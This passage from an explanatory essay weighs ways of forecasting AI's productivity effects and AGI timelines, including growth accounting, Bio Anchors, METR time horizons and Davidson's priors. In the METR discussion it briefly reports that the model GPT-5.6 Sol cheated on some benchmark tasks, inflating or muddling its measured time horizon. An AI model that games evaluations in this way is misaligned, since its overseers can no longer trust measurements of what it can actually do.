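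The same paper counts 30 years from electricity's invention to its productivity gains. It applies the same lag to machine learning, starting from its rise in the 1990s, which puts AI's gains in the mid-2020s. Starting from ChatGPT instead would put them in the 2050s. The adoption records provide no rule for choosing between these starting points.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, avoided the historical parallel in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) and worked up from individual tasks. His method still treats AI like earlier tools, as something that makes certain existing tasks cheaper. It relies on Hulten's theorem, a result in growth accounting: if tasks that make up 1% of the economy become 10% cheaper, the economy as a whole gains about 0.1%. For AI the sum is:

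**productivity gain over ten years = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those where using AI pays × saving in labour cost × labour's share of total cost**

Aghion and Bunel put their own numbers into the same formula and got nearly ten times as much.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% |
| Exposed tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% |
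| Labour's share of cost | 57% | 57% |
| Gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

The share of exposed tasks accounts for about half of the gap (on a logarithmic scale, since the inputs multiply). Changing only this input in Acemoglu's version, from 19.9% to 60%, triples the result to 0.21 points a year. The 19.9% comes from a 2023 study of which tasks language models could speed up. The 60% comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require. It doesn't measure a share of GDP, but Aghion and Bunel assume that the GDP share would be similar.

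The second input, the share of exposed tasks where AI is cost-effective, explains another third. Acemoglu's 23% is an estimate for computer vision at 2024 costs, and he keeps it fixed for ten years. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs fall by 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50%. Their assumption is better, because computing costs have fallen for decades and a ten-year forecast shouldn't assume that the decline stops. The third input depends on which experiments are counted. Acemoglu averaged a 14% gain in customer service with a 40% gain in professional writing, and left out a programming experiment that found a 56% gain because its task was so narrow.

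More recent estimates tend to be higher than Acemoglu's, and some are also higher than Aghion and Bunel's. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applied the method to a wider range of occupations and estimated a gain of roughly 0.15 points a year. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) modelled 65 US industries separately and found a gain of up to 0.9 points, compared with at most 0.6 in their 2024 forecast. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's result with estimates of 0.7 to 1.8 points from the AI company Anthropic, which used the same framework. Anthropic's figures for time savings were far larger than Acemoglu's 27%, but they came from conversations with its own model, Claude, and relied on Claude's estimates of how long each task would have taken without help.

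A few economists begin with investment instead of tasks. The economist Jonathan Haskel, in the abstract of a talk hosted by the research institute MS2Discovery, extends recent trends in spending on software, data and other intangibles. His central estimate is that AI will add as much as 1 point a year in the US and about 0.3 points in Europe. Across the literature, Haskel and Corrado report a range for labour productivity from 0.12 points, which is Acemoglu's, to 3.5 points. (Acemoglu's 0.07 becomes 0.12 when divided by labour's share of 57%, the usual way of allowing for the extra capital that firms install.)

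Verschuere and Cameron, writing for the economics site ProMarket, attribute the spread in estimates to models that focus on what AI can do now instead of how fast it will be adopted and how much of each job it will eventually affect. That fairly describes the 19.9% figure, which comes from a study done before AI agents could work on software for hours at a time.

A more basic limit is that the formula cannot produce explosive growth, whatever the evidence about AI. If AI could help with every task in the economy, paid for itself in all of them, and saved 40% of the labour cost, the gain over ten years would be 23%, or about 2 points a year. If AI made all labour free, the formula would still give only 57%, which is less than 5% a year. Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, and the sum also leaves out any effect of AI on the discovery of new ideas, as Aghion and Bunel acknowledge.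 A low number from this method is reasonable if AI remains a tool that makes existing work cheaper, but it is not evidence that AI will remain one.

### AI as Normal Technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for including AI in this class. By "normal" they meant that AI would change the world through the same gradual process as earlier technologies, over decades, with people in control of it. They also counted electricity and the internet as normal, so the term did not imply that AI was unimportant.

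In their account, a technology passes through four stages before it changes an economy, and each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen. Researchers develop new methods, companies build products on them, people and firms start using the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits adapt, as factories did to the electric motor.

- **Methods.** The number of AI papers has grown enormously, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that ideas had kept pace, because researchers crowd into whatever is already popular.
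- **Products.** A system that usually works is often not good enough to sell, and developers may only be able to close the gap with experience in the real world. Self-driving cars took about two decades to get from winning desert races to carrying passengers, partly because a car that is still learning can't safely drive everywhere.
- **Use.** People need time to learn what a tool is good for, and hospitals and courts have reasons to be slow. One widely used American system for predicting sepsis missed two-thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguished having tried AI from relying on it. In a survey from August 2024, about 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours.
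- **Adaptation.** Firms have to reorganise, and legislators and professions have to rewrite their rules. This was the slowest part of electrification.

The stages come one after another, so faster progress in the first does little to shorten the last. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected adoption to take decades even if AI's abilities improved very quickly. A model that can pass the bar exam does not change how a law firm works, whether clients are willing to trust the model, or the rules on who may appear in court.

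### Could AI do the work of adopting itself?

*AI 2027*, a scenario published the same month by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, presents the opposite view. In it, AI systems take over the research at a leading AI company during 2027 and become superhuman by the end of that year. Much of this happens inside the company, which is the first user of its own product, so the research can speed up without any hospital or factory adopting the AI. Most of the four-stage process therefore doesn't apply until the AI is already far more capable than anything Narayanan and Kapoor were discussing.

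The main reply is that AI able to do the job of an engineer or a manager could do much of the work in the later stages of adoption itself. Steam engines and electric motors could not redesign mills or train workers, so that work fell to human engineers and managers, who were scarce and slow to learn. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this case in 2024, describing a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that joins a company the way a new employee does. He thought firms might take so long to fit weaker models into their work that such a worker would arrive first and make most of that effort unnecessary.

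Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, added in a 2025 reply that doctors and lawyers had already begun consulting chatbots without waiting for their institutions to decide. *AI 2027* also cites American car makers' switch to building aircraft within a few years during the Second World War as evidence that factories can change quickly when the incentive is strong enough.

Electrification is a useful test of this argument. It was slow partly because few people knew how to lay out a factory for individual motors, and those who did had learned by trying. Capable AI could shorten that part of the delay a great deal. But much of the delay came from old plants that were still worth running, and better advice wouldn't have made it profitable to scrap them. Cleverer engineers wouldn't have done much about the regulation of electricity companies either. Work that consists mostly of software and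 documents has little old equipment to protect, so adoption could be much faster there than in manufacturing or medicine. The argument is strong for office work and AI research, but weaker for the physical economy unless AI also makes new plants far cheaper to build.

The two camps disagree less about the class than about when AI will leave it. In a joint article later in 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several *AI 2027* authors agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built what they called strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future. Garfinkel made a similar distinction in *The impact of artificial intelligence* (2023). He wrote that general-purpose technologies usually transform societies very gradually, but that if AI replaced human labour in most fields, the closest parallels would be the agricultural and industrial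 revolutions.

AI might also have lasting effects without replacing most workers. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) distinguish inventions that raise output once, like the light bulb, from those that keep growth higher for longer. They give the microscope as an example of a tool that makes research more productive. In *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, Crafts (2021) argued that the essence of the industrial revolution was a new method of invention, and that its short-run effect on productivity was small. If AI is also such a method, a forecast based on its first decade in factories and offices would miss most of its effect.

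### The evidence by late 2026

Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on whom a survey asks. The US Census Bureau, which samples 200,000 mostly small firms, found about 17% of them using AI in March 2026, while the consulting firm McKinsey reported 88% in November 2025. Both surveys count firms that use any AI at all, so even the lower figure looks fast beside the record of electric motors, which supplied less than 5% of factory power 19 years after the first power stations. The motor figure measures a share of the actual work. A closer match is the share of working hours spent using AI, which was in the low single digits in 2024.

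US labour productivity grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, according to Syverson. If the faster growth lasted for a decade, income per person would end up about 7% higher than otherwise. The acceleration is smaller than the 1 to 1.5 percentage points that earlier general-purpose technologies added, and it began when investment in AI was still small, so AI is unlikely to have started it alone. Syverson also found that productivity had picked up more in the industries that use AI most, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance, largely because retail did very well with little AI.

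Brynjolfsson is more confident. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports his view that the economy is moving into the "harvest phase" of the J-curve. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It cites a measure of total factor productivity that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. That measure rose by 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while labour productivity rose by about 2.5%. This is evidence against the harvest having already begun, but it is also consistent with the economy still being in the dip of the J-curve.

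Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3% so far, or about 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom. Most of the money spent on data centres went on imports. He called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". The GDP gains come from building AI and from shareholders' wealth, so they are little evidence of what happens when firms use AI.

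So far the data fit the class well, but they would probably look much the same if *AI 2027*'s underlying argument were right and its dates too early. A more direct test is whether AI can already do a skilled employee's work without much help. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. The models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings, which are serious weaknesses in an AI meant to reorganise a company. Two of them matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

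## Trend lines in computing power and in technical performance

Records of growth and adoption give little indication of when transformative AI will arrive. Forecasters who want a date usually extend a trend, most often the price of computing power, which has fallen at a fairly steady exponential rate for decades. They argue that machines will match human abilities once enough computation becomes affordable. The forecast date therefore depends on how much computation is enough and how fast the affordable amount grows.

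The best-known version of this trend is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years, and chipmakers kept close to that pace for decades. People now use the name loosely for any steady fall in the price of computing. Moore's law is an odd reference class because its members are earlier periods of a single trend.

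### Moravec and Kurzweil

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the argument in *Mind Children* (1988). He knew roughly how much computing a robot needed to detect edges and motion as well as a human retina does, and he scaled this up to the size of the brain to get about 10^13 operations a second. He then used the trend in computing prices to predict humanlike performance in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and in a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

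His hardware forecast was too cautious. Virginia Tech built a machine of roughly that speed for about $5 million in 2003, and a $700 graphics card could match it by 2017. But no machine in 2010 came near humanlike performance.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the human brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He expected a $1,000 computer to match this by about 2020. A graphics card at that price in 2020, allowing for inflation, was more than 500 times too slow at ordinary precision. Kurzweil also expected a computer to pass for human in conversation by 2029, and that date now looks far more plausible than it did in 1999.

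Moravec was right about the hardware but wrong about what it would do by 2010. Kurzweil's hardware forecast was wrong, though his forecast of ability may turn out to be nearly right. Cheap computation evidently doesn't produce ability by itself. The two men's estimates of the brain's computing power also differ by a factor of 2,000, or 11 doublings, which takes 22 years at Moore's pace of one doubling every two years.

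### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated how much computation it takes to run a mind, but training one takes far more. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra therefore estimated, in five steps, when someone could afford to train a transformative model.

1. She estimated that the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second, give or take a few orders of magnitude, and allowed a transformative model about ten times as many.
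2. She made several guesses, the "anchors", at how much computation it would take to train such a model.
3. She lowered the requirement over time, because better algorithms get the same performance from less computation.
4. She projected what the largest training run could afford. The price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, and spending would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of US GDP.
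5. For each year, she worked out the chance that the affordable amount would exceed the requirement, averaging over the anchors by weight.

| Anchor | What it takes as a guide | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation by one brain from birth to adulthood | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with tasks lasting hours or days | 30% |
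| Long horizon | The same, with tasks lasting months or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable values as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | Computation by all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that none of these would be enough.

The lifetime anchor starts from 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds (about 32 years), or 10^24 operations in total. That was only ten times what OpenAI had used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and Cotra raised it because networks learn much less efficiently than children. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a nematode worm's that performed 10^4 operations a second. Over a billion years, this comes to roughly 10^41 operations.

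The three horizon anchors multiply the computation per second of experience by the number of training examples and the length of each example. With round figures of 10^16 operations per second and 10^14 examples, the total is 10^30 operations if each example lasts a second and 3 × 10^37 if each lasts a year.

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2052, with roughly a 10% chance by 2031 and nearly 80% by 2100. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate much of AI research would be enough to be transformative.

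### Bio Anchors against the record

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, early 2026) looks back at Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast, using a 2025 review by John Crox that compared the model's inputs with data and projections from Epoch AI. Cotra had expected effective compute (the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it) to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold a year, as computation grew 3.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3.0-fold.

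Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude. Starting from 2020, growth of 3.6-fold a year would cover that distance in 22 years, or by about 2042. Growth of 10.7-fold a year would cover it in 12 years, or by about 2032. Crox also put Epoch's numbers into Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model, and its AGI date moved from 2043 to 2030.

Most of the error came from algorithms, the input Cotra had studied least. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. She assumed about 30% because she doubted that progress on a narrow benchmark would carry over to a transformative model. Epoch's figure is 200%. Her caution accounts for about a third of the gap between her estimate and Epoch's on a logarithmic scale. The rest arose because researchers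 had already made most of the easy gains on that benchmark, and progress at the frontier was much faster.

Critics at the time mostly attacked other parts of the model. Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. The blogger Nostalgebraist thought the model was little more than an assumption that Moore's law would continue, and added almost in passing that the forecast for algorithms had very little basis. Alexander thinks that with this last remark Nostalgebraist identified the input that mattered most. The strange anchors mattered much less, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. Keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

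This is a good record for the trends, but nobody can check the estimate of how much computation AGI takes until someone builds it. The corrected date of 2030 fits with other recent forecasts (Sarma and colleagues put the central estimates of compute-based models in the 2030s), but many of those forecasters use the same data. The original model also gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median, largely because it treated uncertain growth rates as fixed numbers.

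### Computing power in 2026

The trend that matters now, growth in training computation, is much steeper than Moore's law. According to Stanford's 2025 AI Index, as reported in Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026), training computation doubles about every five months, which is more than fivefold growth a year. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, implies about 1.4-fold growth a year. Most of the difference comes from companies buying more chips and running them for longer.

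The largest training runs can't keep growing this fast indefinitely. According to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, an analysis for Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year and chip sales 2.5-fold, the run's share of the world's new chips doubles every year. A run that needed 5% of them today would need all of them in a little over four years. Electricity is also a constraint, because the power that training requires doubles about every year, which would be a thousandfold increase in a decade.

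Better algorithms could make up for part of a slowdown in hardware, but the two trends aren't independent. Some algorithms help mainly in very large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. If runs stop growing, some of the measured progress in algorithms stops too. Davidson suspects the effect is small, given how AI companies probably measure their progress, but he wants them to publish the data.

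### The length of tasks that AI can complete

Computation is an input, and a trend in an input is not a trend in ability. METR measures ability directly. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model they fitted a curve to its success rate:

**chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)**

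*t* is how long the task takes a person, and *k* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's "50% time horizon". The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do, in terms of human working time. The model itself usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, according to the blog emptysqua.re. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 had reached about 110 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every seven months, and growth has since sped up. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the leading model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of passing 40 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she called her forecasts much too conservative.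 METR updated its measurements in November. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

These numbers are less precise than they look. METR's earlier set of 228 tasks had only five that take people 16 hours or more. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, and according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, its horizon was 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 if it counted them as successes. METR regarded none of these figures as robust. The trend is more reliable than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that a systematic error could change the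 horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis.

A steady doubling time doesn't mean that ability grows steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more generally that, unlike the Celsius scale for temperature, no measure of AI ability has units of equal size, so exponential growth on the chart may not mean exponential growth in what people care about.

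The tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. For the November update, METR added some tasks that need judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

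### From a doubling time to a date

To turn this trend into a date, a forecaster has to decide what horizon would count as transformative:

**months to wait = doubling time × log₂(threshold/current horizon)**

Suppose the horizon was 40 hours on 20 November 2026. A working year of 2,000 hours is 50 times longer, or 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take 20 months.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Date at 3.6 months per doubling | Date at 7 months per doubling |
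|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | July 2028 | March 2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | July 2029 | February 2032 |

Making the threshold ten times longer adds one year at the faster pace, nearly two at the slower one, and almost seven at the pace of Moore's law. A steep trend makes the choice of threshold less important, which is the best reply to the complaint that any threshold is a guess. *AI 2027* guesses that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months to start seriously improving itself, and that range spans about a year at either pace in the table.

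The reply works only if long, checkable tasks are the right thing to measure. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels. If judgement improves at the same rate as software skills but is a hundredfold behind, the lag adds about two years at the faster pace. If judgement improves much more slowly, or depends on something that training on checkable tasks doesn't teach, the dates in the table are too early, and the chart can't show by how much.

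The dates could also be too late, because AI now helps to build AI. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution explains most of the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

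In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that doubling the overall pace of AI research requires speeding up the researchers' work about tenfold, since they also need computation for experiments. If the effect compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation departs from the steady trend that made this reference class credible, and it depends on a feedback loop for which there is about a year of data.

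### How often technologies jump ahead of their trends

A trend line also implies that progress won't be sudden. In a 2020 study, the research group AI Impacts tested this assumption on 37 technological trends, including the length of bridges, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the temperature at which materials superconduct. For each notable advance, the researchers extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years of progress at the previous rate the advance equaled.

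"Discontinuous progress in history: an update" found ten events that were clearly worth more than a century of progress on at least one trend. They included the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first nuclear weapons in 1945 and a superconductor from 1987. Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps. About a third of the trends contained at least one large jump, and the average rate was one per trend per thousand years.

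Taken at face value, this gives any one measure of AI about a 1% chance of a large jump in a decade. The true base rate is probably lower, because the researchers picked many of the trends after someone suggested they contained a jump. But AI has many trends, and a jump in one important ability might be enough.

The study's measure also fits AI badly. At one doubling every seven months, a century of progress is 171 doublings, so no advance in AI could qualify as large. Much smaller jumps can matter. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* concerns how well a model does without writing out its reasoning. From data up to April 2026, the researchers had expected a horizon of 30 minutes by the end of the decade, but GPT-6 Astra probably reached 15 to 40 minutes in 2026. AI Impacts would not have counted a jump of three or four years even as small, but it is a very large change at AI's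 recent pace.

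## How long ambitious research goals take to reach

Extending a trend gives a date for AGI only if someone can estimate how much computation or ability is enough. A forecaster who trusts no such estimate can instead use the history of research to judge how often a serious field reaches a goal this ambitious in a given year. Davidson (2021) made the most careful forecast of this kind in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He imagined a person isolated since 1956 who has heard only how much effort goes into AI each year and that nobody has built AGI. He asked what probability that person should give to AGI by 2036.

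### Why Laplace's rule gives implausible answers

The field of AI conventionally dates from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2020 researchers had gone 64 years without building AGI. Laplace's rule then gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the following year and a 20% chance by 2036. In 1956, the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance within a year and a 91% chance within ten, even though people already knew that ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year. This early overconfidence also inflates the later estimates, although they look reasonable, because the rule lowers the probability only as years of failure accumulate.

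A high starting chance of success also makes years of failure stronger evidence that AGI is impossible. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and, if it is possible, a 1 in 10 chance of success in the first year. By 2020, 64 years without AGI should have raised the forecaster's probability that it is impossible from 20% to 67%. Few people would treat those years as such strong evidence. If the first-year chance is 1 in 300, the probability rises only to 23%.

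### The first-trial probability

Davidson therefore let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, the first-trial probability, written here as *p*. After *n* failed years, the chance of success in the next one is:

**chance next year = 1/(1/p + n)**

Multiplying the chances of failure year by year, as in the earthquake example, gives the chance over a longer period:

**chance within the next *m* years = m/(1/p + n + m − 1)**

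Setting *p* to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule. Setting it to 1/300, the value Davidson preferred, gives a 50% chance of success within the first 299 years.

By the end of 2026, AGI research will have gone 70 years without success. With *p* at 1/300, the chance of AGI in 2027 is 1/370. The chance is 10/379, or 2.6%, by the end of 2036 and 74/443, or 17%, by 2100.

In this model, seventy years of failure have lowered the yearly chance of reaching AGI only from 0.33% to 0.27%, so the long history of failed attempts is weak evidence that AGI is far off. Under it, a very low forecast has to come mostly from a belief that AGI was likely from the start to take many centuries.

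### Where 1/300 comes from

Davidson used four reference classes to choose *p*. He found the most informative to be ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 past successes, which took a median of 75 years, and argued that a field like AI should have at least a 3% chance of reaching a central aim within a century. That puts *p* above 1/3000. His conservative estimate was a 25% chance within a century, and his optimistic one was 50% within 50 years.

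Two other classes set upper limits on *p*. If scientific fields in 2020 were trying to build ten technologies that would transform the world, a high *p* for each would imply several transformations a decade, whereas Davidson expected less than half a transformation per decade. He also reasoned that AGI can't be more likely in a given year than transformative developments in general, and he assumed that two such developments had occurred in history.

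The last class, notable mathematical conjectures, has the best data. AI Impacts found that an open conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved each year. Davidson still considered this class the least informative, because he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

The table converts each value of *p* into forecasts made at the end of 2026.

| Class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 |
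|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible technologies, optimistic | 1/50 | 7.8% | 38% |
| Feasible technologies, conservative | 1/300 | 2.6% | 17% |
| Feasible technologies, lower limit | 1/3000 | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| High-impact technologies sought in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 5.6% | below 30% |
| Past transformative developments | below 1/130 | below 4.8% | below 27% |
| Mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 4.0% | 24% |
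| Laplace's rule, for comparison | 1/2 | 12% | 51% |

Davidson combined the classes by judgement. He favoured a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 and said he would choose about 1/300, "perhaps higher", if he had to pick one number. He called all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more in either direction.

### Flight, the Moon, the genome and fusion

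Some familiar goals show how much room there is for disagreement. How long each one took depends on when the count starts.

| Goal | Shorter count | Longer count |
|---|---|---|
| Powered flight, 1903 | 4 years, from the Wright brothers' first experiments | 104 years, from George Cayley's 1799 design for a fixed-wing aircraft |
| Moon landing, 1969 | 8 years, from President Kennedy's commitment | 66 years, from Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 work on space rockets |
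| Human genome, 2003 | 13 years, from the start of the Human Genome Project | 50 years, from the discovery of DNA's structure |
| Fusion power | Not reached | 75 years so far, from the first American programme in 1951 |

If we treat each time as the median for goals of its kind, the shorter times imply a *p* between 1/5 and 1/14, and the longer ones a *p* between 1/51 and 1/105. The shorter times are measured from a point when someone already had a workable plan. Kennedy set his deadline after rockets had put satellites and a man into orbit, and the genome project began when machines could already read DNA, though slowly and expensively. AI researchers in 1956 had the aim but no such plan, so the longer times are the better comparison.

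Even the date when a goal was reached can be debatable. The 2003 human genome sequence left out about 8% of the genome, which researchers filled in only in 2022. In December 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, but the lasers had drawn about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the reaction released. People are also likely to disagree about when AGI has been reached, since AI does some cognitive tasks far better than people and others much worse.

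A bigger problem is that the list favours goals that were reached. People remember the Moon landing and forget the programmes that failed, which makes success look more common and quicker than it is. Davidson acknowledged this bias in his list and tried to correct for it. Without a correction, a median of 75 years implies a *p* of 1/76 and a 57% chance of success within a century. His conservative estimate cuts this to 25%, roughly what he would get by adding 14 forgotten failures to the 11 successes. Nobody knows whether 14 is the right number. Counting the failures would require a list of goals that scientists wrote down before anyone knew which would succeed, and Davidson suggested compiling one as future work.

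Fusion fits his estimate quite well, because with *p* at 1/300, a goal has an 80% chance of still being unachieved after 75 years. Older ambitions could lower the estimate further. Reviewers of Davidson's report suggested a class of ancient dreams such as immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the Moon. People have achieved only the last of these, after thousands of years, but for most of that time hardly anyone was doing research that could have led to it.

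### Counting researchers and computation

A year in which ten people work on AI should not count as much as a year in which a hundred thousand do, so Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total AI research done so far. Under this definition, each doubling of that total adds the same number of trials, however many researchers it takes.

He used growth in the number of US researchers as the baseline for an ordinary field. That number had grown by 4.3% a year since 1930, while the number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year over two decades. At those rates, one year of AI research contains about as many trials as two and a half years in an ordinary field. Calculated from 2020, this raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. The same calculation from the end of 2026 gives 5%.

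His third definition was a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run. To choose *p*, he had to estimate how much computation a given amount of research was equivalent to. In the study of image classifiers that Cotra also relied on, the computation needed had halved about 5.5 times in seven years, while the total amount of AI research had roughly doubled. He therefore treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation. Averaging the result with estimates based on the biological anchors that Cotra used gave him 15% by 2036.

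| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more research in total | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computation in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 25% |
| Davidson's combined estimate for 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Davidson's combined estimate for 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

For the central estimate, Davidson gave each definition a weight of 30% and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusted the weights for how badly each definition had done by 2020. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Epoch AI's summary, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), puts the figure for 2050 at about 11%. The probability rises slowly after 2036 because Davidson expected growth in the number of researchers to slow and spending on computation to level off.

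He also calculated that his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6% if 2025 ended without AGI, as it did. That calculation uses his 2021 forecast of computation, which has turned out much too low. He assumed that the largest training run in 2036 would cost $1 billion and that computing would be a hundred times cheaper than in 2020, which makes the run about 20,000 times the size of GPT-3's. Training runs growing 3.6-fold to fivefold a year, the range of the measurements in the last section, would reach that size between 2026 and 2028. This faster growth means that more trials have already failed, but also that many more will take place by 2036. The second effect is larger if the growth continues.

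### Are these really trials?

Inventions depend on earlier inventions. No amount of effort would have produced an electric light bulb in ancient Greece, and nobody could have built AGI in 1957. The yearly chance of success should therefore start near zero and climb, but in Davidson's basic model it is highest in the first year and falls from then on. The model fits a search like Thomas Edison's, in which he tried one filament material after another until something worked, much better than it fits the whole history of electric lighting.

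Davidson agreed that the assumption was unrealistic but argued that it made little difference to the result. He built another version in which AGI needs several independent achievements, each with its own series of trials, and kept the chance of success in the first century at 25%. With two achievements, the chance by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4%, and with a hundred it rose to 6.9%. In this version, success is less likely in the early decades and more likely later. When he required the achievements to happen in order, the yearly chance was again within a factor of two of the basic model's after about 50 years.

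This reply depends on not knowing how many steps are left. For all the isolated forecaster knows, there is only one. Davidson uses Laplace's rule to show how much this matters. If one achievement is missing after 64 years, the chance of getting it by 2036 is 20%. If three independent ones are missing, the chance of getting all three by then is 0.8%. Anyone who follows AI has some idea of what is missing, and would be wrong to forecast as if they had none.

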